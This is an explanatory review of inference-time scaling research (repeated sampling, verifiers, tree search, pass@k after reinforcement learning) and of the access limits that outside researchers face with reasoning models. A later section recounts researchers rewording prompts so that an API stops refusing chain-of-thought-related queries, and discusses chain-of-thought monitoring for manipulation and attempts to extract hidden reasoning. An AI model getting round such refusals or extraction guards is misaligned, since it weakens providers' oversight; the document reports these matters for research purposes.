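Few tasks have a checker as good as VAL. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored repeated attempts against the correct answers to find out how much models could gain from perfect checking. This Microsoft Research study covered four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and five reasoning models: o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking.

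The eight tasks were AIME problems, olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, GPQA Diamond, and the five in the table below. Each model normally answered every question five times. The o1 scores are averages over single attempts.

| Task | What the model had to do | o1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | Find true/false values that satisfy a set of conditions | 88.9% | o3-mini 96.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.9% |
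| Traveling salesman | Find the shortest round trip through 6 to 13 cities | 45.8% | o3-mini 56.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.4% |
| BA-Calendar | Find a meeting time that meets every constraint | at least 80% | conventional models below 50% |
| Maze | Answer multiple-choice questions about a path | about 80% | most others 40–50% |
| SpatialMap | Work out the relative positions of places | 83.8% | o3-mini about 80% |

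On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 76–78%, about the same as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reasoning models did much better than conventional models on 3SAT and the traveling-salesman problem, but on Maze, DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models did worse than Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model. Accuracy fell as problems became harder. Every model began to struggle with the traveling-salesman problem at about ten cities, and beyond that size the reasoning models' token use levelled off while their accuracy kept falling.

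Balachandran and colleagues summarized the five answers by their average, majority vote, best and worst. The best-of-5 score is coverage with five attempts. It was typically 10 to 15 points above the average on 3SAT and the traveling-salesman problem, and 15 to 25 points above on Maze. The gap was smaller for o1 on the calendar task.

Like other coverage figures, these are upper bounds on what a selection rule could achieve. The perfect verifier checks answers against the answer key, which a real system doesn't have, so a real system will usually score lower.

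For some tasks, though, a user can reach the bound. Checking a proposed solution to a 3SAT problem takes one pass through the conditions. With the traveling-salesman problem, proving that a route is the shortest can be as hard as finding it, but choosing among five routes is easy. A script can discard invalid routes, measure the others and submit the shortest. If the five include an optimal route, the script will submit one, though the user won't know whether it is optimal.

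The upper bound is also inflated on multiple-choice questions. Five random guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o had the lowest best-of-5 score of the nine models, only 3.5 points below the best reasoning model's average. GPT-4o's score is close to what random guessing would achieve, so this narrow gap is weak evidence about the quality of its reasoning, though Balachandran and colleagues took it as a sign that conventional models often produce a sound line of reasoning that a better verifier could pick out.

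### Retrying with a critic that knows the answer

In the study's serial test, if the model's attempt was wrong, a critic explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, and the model tried again. The critic was the same model with access to the correct answer.

This too shows what might be possible with very good feedback. A critic without the answer key could miss a mistake or object to a correct solution. The answer key also determined when to stop, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

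Balachandran and colleagues extended the parallel and serial tests for GPT-4o and o1 on AIME 2025 and on two sets of 100 traveling-salesman problems, one easy and one hard. GPT-4o made up to 256 independent attempts or 32 serial ones. On the easy set, its accuracy rose from 42% to 95%, nearly matching o1. On AIME, coverage rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled. On the hard set, extra attempts made little difference.

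The number of possible routes could explain much of this contrast. With six cities, the smallest size in the benchmark, there are only 60 round trips, so 256 random guesses would include any particular one about 99% of the time. With 13 cities, there are about 240 million round trips.

o1 improved with both methods, but retrying with the critic helped it more than independent attempts did. GPT-4o did better with independent attempts on AIME, where it may have been less able to explain a mathematical error even with the answer in hand. So o1's own chain of thought hadn't exhausted the value of outside feedback. How much of that value would remain with a realistic critic is unclear, because the study didn't test one in this loop.

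### The cost of asking the same question again

The five runs also showed that the same reasoning model could use very different numbers of tokens on the same question, even when all five answers were correct. The variation was especially pronounced for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Balachandran and colleagues call this "cost nondeterminism". The cost of one run may therefore be a poor estimate of the cost of the next, and a loop with a variable number of retries adds to the uncertainty.

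Using more tokens didn't reliably make a model more accurate. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within about three points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. o1 had one of the best combinations of accuracy and token use on at least five of the eight benchmarks. Its consistently correct answers also tended to be short, so an unusually long response was a reason to check the answer.

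### Tree search: a new answer or a better one

When feedback comes as a score, a script must either improve an existing answer or start afresh with each model call. It can waste calls on a bad idea if it always refines, but starting afresh every time throws away answers that are nearly right. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, introduces Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS), a method that chooses between the two before every call.

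Each node in the tree is a complete answer with a score between 0 and 1. For a program, this could be the share of example tests that it passes. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The script starts at the original question and estimates how well a new answer would score, compared with continuing from each existing answer.
2. If an existing answer looks more promising, the script moves to it and makes the same kind of choice there. If a new answer looks better, it stops.
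3. It calls the model. At the top of the tree the model writes a fresh answer, and further down it revises the answer at that node using the feedback.
4. The script scores the result and updates its estimates for the branch.

The estimates are probability distributions because a future answer's score is uncertain. The script draws one random value from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest value, a technique known as Thompson sampling. It usually chooses options with high expected scores, but sometimes chooses ones with uncertain scores.

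Suppose three fresh programs pass one, two and four of five tests. The search will probably refine the third. If several revisions still pass only four tests, the estimate for that branch settles near 0.8. The estimate for a fresh program may remain more uncertain, so a draw from it will sometimes be higher, and the search will then start again from the question.

Repeated sampling is the special case in which the script always starts from scratch. Standard tree search lies in between, but it fixes the number of branches per node in advance (five in this study). Misaki and colleagues compared the methods using two non-reasoning models, with up to 128 calls per problem. The table shows one of the three versions of AB-MCTS they tested.

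| Benchmark and model | Repeated sampling | Standard tree search | AB-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7% | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| CodeContest, GPT-4o | 37.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2% | 43.8% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4o | 15.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling by one to three points on the programming benchmarks and lost by a similar margin on the ARC puzzles. When Misaki and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 up to 512 calls on the puzzles, AB-MCTS overtook repeated sampling, whose scores had begun to level off. Constant refinement did worst on the puzzles, scoring 8.7% with GPT-4o, probably because a first answer based on the wrong rule is hard to repair.

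DeepSeek had struggled with tree search partly because its learned model was poor at judging unfinished solutions. AB-MCTS avoids that problem by scoring complete answers, but it still needs a score that reflects real progress. Misaki and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable scorer can be hard to build.

### AB-MCTS on reasoning models

In *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, Sakana AI also tested the method on OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, using 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the second and harder version of the benchmark. The model wrote programs to transform the grids, and the script scored each program by how many worked examples it reproduced.

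With 250 calls per puzzle, repeated sampling found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles and AB-MCTS for 27.5%. The difference became clearer after about 50 calls. This is direct evidence that guided search can improve a reasoning model's results with the same number of calls, but 4.5 points is only about five puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Both percentages measure coverage. A program can reproduce all the examples and still apply the wrong rule to the test grid, so matching the examples isn't enough to identify the right program to submit. Sakana AI also let the search choose among o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 for each call. Together, the models found a correct program for more than 30% of the puzzles, but the score fell to 19.2% when a simple rule was used to choose two answers to submit. The report on these tests doesn't give this second score for o4-mini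 alone, so it doesn't show whether AB-MCTS would have improved the model's submitted answers.

Methods that make the same number of calls can also differ in price and running time. A refinement prompt includes earlier answers and feedback, so the input is longer and each call is more expensive. If the search makes one call at a time, 250 one-minute calls take more than four hours, while repeated sampling can run them all at once. For someone who needs an answer quickly, the relevant comparison is between the search and as many parallel samples as can be run for the same money in the same time.

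## Why gains shrink when methods are stacked, and how to test for it

At least five different causes can explain why an added method does little for a reasoning model, as PlanSearch did for o1-mini. People often call any of them "diminishing returns", but a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### What "diminishing returns" can mean

Gains may shrink because the benchmark is near its ceiling. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, lists AIME 2026 scores for eight leading models of mid-2026, seven of which scored between 94.6% and 98.3%. The exam has 30 problems, so the best model missed half a problem on average, and no added method could have improved its score by more than that. If saturation is the cause, the same method should help the same model more on a harder benchmark. The ceiling can also be below 100% if the answer key contains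 errors. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of 128 grade-school problems, it failed to match the official answer to only one, and that answer was wrong.

Gains can also shrink because two methods solve the same problems. Suppose a plain model fails 40 of 100 problems. Longer reasoning solves 20 of these, and a vote among short attempts solves 16. If 12 problems are in both groups, together the methods solve 20 + 16 − 12 = 24, so the vote adds only 4 problems to longer reasoning's 20. Chance alone would put about 8 problems in both groups (16 × 20/40). A larger overlap suggests that the methods do similar work, or that some failures are easy for any method to fix. Overall scores don't show which problems were solved, so measuring the overlap requires a list of those solved by the plain model, by each method alone and by both together. OpenAI described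 something like this overlap when it said that o3's training had made o1-ioi's hand-built selection unnecessary.

If a model keeps trying the same wrong idea, extra samples use more compute without raising coverage. The sign is that coverage stays flat over several doublings of the number of samples, while a different prompt or model solves some of the remaining problems. Counting responses that look different is not enough, because openings can become much more alike while final answers stay almost as varied. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small open model before and after reinforcement learning. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the average number of different openings fell from 15.6 to 3.2, but the average number of different final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0.

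When the selection rule misses correct candidates, drawing more samples keeps raising coverage but not final accuracy. A better test or judge would then help more than further samples.

Finally, the curve may simply be logarithmic, like the one in OpenAI's compute chart for o1. A problem that a model solves 10% of the time takes about 7 attempts for an even chance of success. At 1% it takes 69, and at 0.1% it takes 693. If a benchmark has about as many problems in each of these ranges, every tenfold increase in attempts brings in a similar number of them. Brown and colleagues found that a formula of this form fits many coverage curves:

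coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where k is the number of samples and a and b are negative. With a = −1.6 and b = −0.3, for example, coverage is 20% with one sample, 45% with 10, 67% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. The gains of 25, 22 and 15 points look fairly steady, but the last one costs a hundred times as much as the first. Stacking also multiplies costs. Sixteen samples of a chain that is ten times as long cost about 160 times as much as one short answer.

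### Two models and three problems

A model that does better on one attempt can gain less from extra attempts, even when it has plenty of room to improve. Wang and colleagues' PlanSearch paper illustrates this with two hypothetical models and three problems. Model A's solve rates on the problems are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and model B's are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The table gives each model's average pass@k.

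| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 2 | 63% | 24% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 67% | 84% |
| 100 | 70% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues put the crossover at roughly 20 attempts, but by their formula the models are almost level at 10, and B is ahead from 11.

After k attempts, one more attempt raises the chance of having solved a problem by

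p × (1 − p)^k

This gain is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), so the 21st attempt helps most on problems the model solves about 5% of the time. It adds 1.8 points on B's hardest problem but only 0.1 on A's hardest, which A is still very unlikely to solve. It adds almost nothing on A's other two problems because A has almost certainly solved them already.

The ceiling explains only part of the difference. Going from 1 to 20 attempts eliminates 30% of A's failures and 81% of B's. A single-attempt score can't predict this, because it gives only the average success rate and not how the rate varies across problems. A third model that solved every problem 53% of the time would match A on one attempt and reach 99.9% with ten.

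This could be one reason newer models gained less from parallel attempts in the AI Security Institute's study. But better models don't have to resemble A. If training raised B's success rates to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, it would outperform the old B at every number of attempts. The result depends on how training affects the hardest problems, which researchers have disagreed about since 2025.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

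Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They reasoned that if the training taught a model to solve new problems, it would stay ahead even when both versions had many attempts. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts.

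Training had made the models more like model A. They solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more that they never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model trains on the reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole curve.

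With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Random guessing among the whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a 23% chance of hitting an AIME answer within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. With one unclear case excluded, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

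Zhang and colleagues' later results show what this means for adding sampling to a trained model. For each of 120 AIME problems, they drew hundreds of samples from Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning, and from a hybrid of the two versions.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
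| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

One attempt by the trained model gives about the same coverage as four by the base model. At 64 attempts, the trained model needs about half as many as the base model for the same coverage, and at 256 it has no advantage. Sampling 256 times adds less to the trained model's coverage (42 points) than to the base model's (51 points), even though the trained model is ahead at every smaller budget in the table.

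The hybrid mostly samples from the base model. Where the two models' top-ranked next tokens differ, at about 4% of positions, it uses the trained model's token. The hybrid almost matches the trained model on one attempt and beats it by 6 points at 256 attempts, so accuracy can improve without a loss of coverage. Its lead over the base model is less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points. It also runs both models at every step, so it uses more compute than either model alone for the same number of attempts.

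### Re-testing the crossovers

Some of the published crossovers may be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) points out that estimates for neighboring values of k reuse the same samples, so an error at one point tends to carry over to the next. Establishing a crossover requires a single test of the whole curve that supports both an early lead and a later loss. Yang re-tested nine public models at token limits of 3,000 to 16,000. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after Yang corrected for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models.

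Token limits also distort the comparison, because unfinished responses count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, the starting model for DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit in 31% of its responses, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR itself, and there was no crossover. On the same 1,000 problems, a crossover appeared at 16,000 tokens but could have been chance, while the data supported one at 32,000.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. The reinforcement learning had started from models that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

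| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt (points) | Lead with 128 attempts (points) | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The crossover occurs in some models but not all. ProRL argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, yet at 128 attempts its model still fell behind the model it was trained from.

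Training improved the models' success rates on hard problems on average. The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could sometimes solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. When Yang gave trained models the beginning of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long, most of the failed problems stayed unsolved. More samples or a vote are unlikely to help with such problems.

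A fall in coverage can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training, models learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts. But they stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so coverage fell. Late training did the most harm for the least benefit. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

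They attribute the fall to the problems used in training. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 is already close to 100%, so more training on that problem can't raise it much but can still make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no successes to reinforce, the training must have worked by making failed approaches less likely.

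GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first showed the model a teacher's solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, using 20 problems in each of three rounds. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas came from a teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have found them alone.

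The two sides may be describing different cases. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a proof that a crossover occurs if and only if training lowers success on the hardest problems and the benchmark covers that range finely enough. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that concentrating on one approach helps with easy problems, while problems at the edge of a model's ability need a variety of approaches.

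The evidence favors Yue and colleagues on what ordinary reinforcement learning mostly does to small open models, but not their stronger claim that it can't take a model beyond what its base can do. For users, the flatter curve matters more than the crossover. Someone who draws ten samples will usually get better results from the trained model, but should expect a smaller gain from sampling than with the base model.

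### Testing a stacking claim

To leave room for improvement, a fair test should include at least several dozen problems that the baseline fails to solve with its full budget. If researchers choose problems because the baseline failed them, they need to run the baseline again on the chosen set, since some of those failures were bad luck. They should also check the grading, because Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, had tests that could give different results for the same program.

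Repeated sampling from the same model is the natural baseline, and it should be tuned as much as the new method, by trying several temperatures, prompts and effort settings on separate problems. GuidedSampling's advantage mostly disappeared after Labiad and colleagues let the baseline's samples vary more. The token limit can also change the result. Yang found that two trained models beat their starting model on one attempt at programming problems when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but did worse at every number of attempts when it was 2,000. A report should therefore state how many responses each method left unfinished.

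Both methods should then cost the same in total. The cost of an added layer includes every plan, criticism, retry and judging call, along with the hidden reasoning tokens and the input processed again on each call. SELF-POT counts its judge's tokens this way. Comparing the methods at several budgets helps, because one that loses at 10 cents a problem may win at a dollar.

The results should report coverage and final accuracy separately. If the layer raises only coverage, the selection rule is failing to pick the additional correct answers. If it raises only final accuracy, the layer is choosing better among answers that plain sampling also finds. Testing the layer on a non-reasoning model as well shows whether it fails there too or only when stacked on a reasoning model.

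Measuring small differences requires repeated runs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same base model's single-attempt accuracy on the same 120 problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%. Adding problems usually helps more than adding samples per problem, because extra samples don't reduce the variation between problems. For one of the comparisons above, Yang estimated that a test with 4,000 problems and 128 samples each would have an 88% chance of detecting the later loss. A test with 1,000 problems and 512 samples each would use the same number of responses but have a 49% chance.

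An invented example shows how a gain can disappear. A developer reports that a planning layer raised a reasoning model's accuracy on 200 programming problems from 52% to 61%. The model costs $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A single attempt uses 1,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, so it costs 8.1 cents. For each problem, the layer makes nine calls:

| Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
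|---|---|---|---|
| 4 plans | 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.4 cents |
| 4 programs | 7,000 | 32,000 | 32.7 cents |
| 1 judgment | 6,000 | 11,000 | 11.6 cents |
| Total | 17,000 | 55,000 | 56.7 cents |

The same money buys seven ordinary attempts, and a script can choose among them by running the example tests that come with each problem.

| Method | Cost per problem | Coverage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
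| One attempt | 8.1 cents | 52% | 52% |
| Four attempts, chosen by tests | 32.4 cents | 65% | 58% |
| Planning layer, four programs | 56.7 cents | 68% | 61% |
| Seven attempts, chosen by tests | 56.7 cents | 70% | 62% |

The layer scores 9 points higher than one attempt and 3 points higher than four, but 1 point lower than seven. Its coverage is also slightly lower at equal cost, so there is no sign that the plans led to solutions ordinary sampling would have missed.

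A 1-point deficit doesn't show that the layer is worse, either. Suppose it solves 14 problems that the seven attempts miss, and misses 16 that they solve. The standard error of the difference is about √(14 + 16) / 200, or 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +4 points. If the two methods kept disagreeing on 15% of problems, the developer would need about 1,500 problems to narrow the interval to plus or minus 2 points.

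## What outside researchers can and cannot test

To test a stacked method fairly, a researcher needs to control the model's settings, count the tokens used reliably, and pay for repeated runs. Explaining the result also requires reading what the model wrote before its answer. Outside researchers who tested o1 could do only some of this, and OpenAI has since removed the model from its standard API.

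### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

When it released o1-preview, OpenAI gave user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought. It explained only monitoring in any detail. OpenAI might one day want to read the chain for signs that the model is manipulating the user. This works only if the model can write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI can't train the chain to follow content rules or please users. But a chain without that training may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to see.

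OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's raw chain of thought from users had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the chain in its answer, and it showed users a model-written summary of the chain.

Willison objected on release day because, as a developer, he wanted to know how a model had handled a complex prompt. He called hiding the key details "a big step backwards". He took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company didn't want rivals to train their models on its reasoning chains.

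OpenAI sent warnings to some users who asked about the model's chain of thought, and threatened to ban people who tried to make the model reveal it, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, citing Ars Technica. In one warning, OpenAI wrote that further violations "may result in loss of access". This is awkward for safety testers, who deliberately try prompts that a company would prefer not to receive.

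The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the chain, and perhaps not to show it to ordinary users, but it doesn't explain why researchers couldn't read it under an agreement. In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models with their chains fully visible, and only advised developers not to show them to users. Competitive advantage seems the likelier reason for keeping o1's chains from researchers. Rivals could have gained a lot from them, since training a smaller model on R1's outputs improved it much more than applying reinforcement learning to it directly.

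Outside researchers can't see o1's raw chain of thought, so their claims about how it reasoned are much weaker than their claims about its scores. Wu and colleagues probably identified their six reasoning patterns from summaries, and Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't tell whether o1-preview repaired a rejected plan or started again.

A summary of the model's reasoning can be hard to interpret even when the question is trivial. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example in which a developer asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." The model may have dropped the idea later in its chain of thought, or the summary may be inaccurate, and only the raw chain could show which.

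### How the limits affected PlanSearch

In Wang and colleagues' test, PlanSearch added only half a point to o1-mini's score. Several limits on access make that result hard to explain.

The full o1 wasn't available to outside developers in the autumn of 2024, so Wang and colleagues tested PlanSearch on o1-mini, which they considered the best o1 model in the API for competitive programming. Their o1 result therefore applies to one small model and may not hold for the full o1. At first, even the two preview models were open only to accounts that had spent at least $1,000 on the API, according to Willison. These models also didn't support tools, batch calls or system prompts (standing instructions that a developer sends separately from the user's message).

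OpenAI also fixed o1-mini's temperature and top-p at 1.0, while Wang and colleagues ran the other models at 0.9 and 0.95. A temperature of T changes the probability p of each possible token to

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the probabilities as they are. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 96% and another 4%. With o1-mini's settings, the second token appears once in 25 times. With the other models' settings, the temperature lowers its probability to 2.8%, and top-p then removes it altogether because the first token already exceeds 95%.

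o1-mini's ordinary samples may therefore have varied slightly more than they would have at the other models' settings, which would leave less for PlanSearch to add. The effect was probably small. When Wang and colleagues tried different temperatures on an ordinary model, repeated sampling improved as the temperature rose but seemed to level off near the top of the range. PlanSearch and repeated sampling also used the same settings on o1-mini, so the fixed values mainly affect comparisons between o1-mini's gain and the other models' gains.

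Cost limited the o1-mini test to one benchmark and 200 attempts per problem, whereas the same team drew up to 10,000 programs per problem from two small open models. Willison's *29 posts tagged “o1”* lists o1-pro at $600 per million output tokens when it reached the API in March 2025, ten times the price of o1-preview. o1-mini launched at a fifth of o1-preview's price. At 3,000 tokens per response, 200 samples for each of 150 problems would cost about $1,100 with o1-mini, $5,400 with o1-preview and $54,000 with o1-pro. PlanSearch costs more because each program takes several model calls.

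The API at first refused about 40% of PlanSearch's queries. Wang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was trying to protect the hidden chain of thought. Each PlanSearch program depends on at least four calls: two rounds of observations, a sketch and the code. If each call independently had a 40% chance of refusal, PlanSearch would complete only about 13% of its programs (0.6^4).

Wang and colleagues reworded the prompts, which brought refusals below 0.5%, and sent the queries that were still refused to GPT-4o. Without the pseudocode step, each program took four calls, so GPT-4o would have contributed to at most about 2% of programs, and the substitution probably made little difference.

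The rewording is a bigger problem for the comparison. Only o1-mini was tested with the reworded version of PlanSearch, so the gap between its gain and the other models' gains could come from the prompts as well as the model. Running the reworded version on GPT-4o would have helped separate the two. If GPT-4o had still gained about 12 points, the new prompts would be an unlikely cause of o1-mini's small gain.

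These limits can't have hidden a large gain at 200 attempts, because repeated sampling left so few problems unsolved. But the limits make it harder to tell whether the gain was small because o1-mini already reasoned internally.

### Measurements only OpenAI could make

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many tokens its highest compute setting allowed, so developers who later chose high effort in the API couldn't tell whether it matched that setting. If an outsider's score was lower than OpenAI's, the cause could have been less compute, a different version of the model or different prompts.

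Outsiders could partly reconstruct the test-time panel of OpenAI's compute chart. Once the full o1 was in the API, they could plot its accuracy against the reported number of tokens at each of its three effort settings. But in ARC Prize's tests, o1 used only three times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, whereas OpenAI's chart covers a factor of 100. The chart's compute axis also has no units, so outsiders couldn't tell where their three points belonged on it.

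Outside researchers could not reproduce OpenAI's plot of o1's accuracy against training compute, because that requires copies of the model from different stages of training. DeepSeek's published curve for R1-Zero shows that accuracy can rise in a similar way under a known training method, but it can't show how much compute OpenAI used.

OpenAI got 93% on AIME by using a learned scorer, which it never released, to choose among 1,000 samples per problem. An outsider could have drawn as many samples for all 30 problems for about $18,000, assuming 10,000 tokens per response and $60 per million tokens. They could then have measured o1's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) and the accuracy of a vote among the 1,000 answers, but not the accuracy of OpenAI's scorer. The 93% is evidence that good selection was possible on this exam, but o1 customers couldn't buy the system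 that achieved it.

### Bills for tokens the user can't see

The user also has to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens. In a sample bill in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (86%) are hidden reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) reports that the proportion is often higher, with reasoning tokens outnumbering answer tokens by ten to one or more.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that customers are paying for operations they can't observe, verify or dispute, and calls for independent audits. The argument concerns what a provider could do and isn't evidence that OpenAI has overcharged anyone.

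*CoIn* proposes a way to audit hidden tokens without revealing the text. The provider computes a digital fingerprint of every hidden token and uses a hash tree to combine the fingerprints into a single code, which would change if any token changed. An auditor can ask for a small sample of fingerprints and check that they fit the code and the claimed token total. Because a provider could pad the chain with meaningless tokens, a second check tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the task. The provider has to cooperate with both checks.

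*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates the length of the chain from the question and answer. This requires less cooperation, but Balachandran and colleagues found that a reasoning model can use very different numbers of tokens on the same question. An estimate is therefore more likely to detect consistent overcharging across many requests than a single inflated bill.

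*Token Inflation* (2026) shows that providers could defeat such audits, for example by rewriting their answers or supplying misleading training data so that the estimator predicts longer chains. Greater transparency doesn't solve the problem if the provider controls the evidence auditors use.

A comparison at equal cost is valid for someone choosing between two services even if the token counts are wrong, because the customer pays the bill either way. But a claim that two methods used equal compute depends on accurate counts. OpenAI's current pro mode adds another difficulty because OpenAI combines the tokens from all the model work behind the final answer into one total, however the service divided that work.

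### When a model is retired

Outsiders had between 10 and 22 months to test each o1 model before OpenAI's scheduled shutdown.

| Model | Entered the API | Shutdown date | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 10 months |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 27 October 2025 | 13 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 months |
| o1-pro | 19 March 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 19 months |

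OpenAI may sometimes sell dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, but researchers can't count on getting it. Without that capacity, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the PlanSearch test on o1-mini or try the controls the test lacked.

Researchers who switch to the replacement OpenAI recommends are no longer testing the original model, and the replacement may not last long either. OpenAI recommended o4-mini as the replacement for o1-mini, then scheduled o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026, the same day as o1. The GPT-4o models that serve as baselines are also being retired. The first version's shutdown date was that same day, and the two later versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

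After a commercial model is withdrawn, researchers can still reanalyze saved responses. For example, they can correct the grading or apply a new selection rule to the saved candidates, but they can't try a new prompt or draw more samples. Anyone who tests a commercial model should therefore save every response with its token count, settings and exact model version.

### What the leading services show in 2026

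OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still withhold the raw chain of thought and charge for all of its tokens. OpenAI provides summaries on request, as Google does for Gemini, though some OpenAI customers have to verify their organization first. OpenAI's API can also carry the reasoning from one call into the next, but in a form developers can't read.

Anthropic has become more restrictive with its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model writes the summary. Recent Claude models don't return even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Several of them may also refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. A method like PlanSearch, which asks for intermediate ideas, could therefore trigger refusals again. Anthropic labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction", so researchers can at least count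 them.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent others from training models on it without authorization, a practice called distillation. This is partly a safety concern, because the other model may gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. But hiding the reasoning also blocks legitimate research. For example, researchers trained s1-32B on reasoning chains from a Google model, but Google's API now returns only summaries.

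Encryption can also interfere with replication. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. If a research group without a linked account resends a saved conversation, the API drops the earlier reasoning and continues without an error, so the group could unknowingly run a different experiment.

Some of the limits on o1-mini's settings also remain. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many companies, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only the default temperature and top-p.

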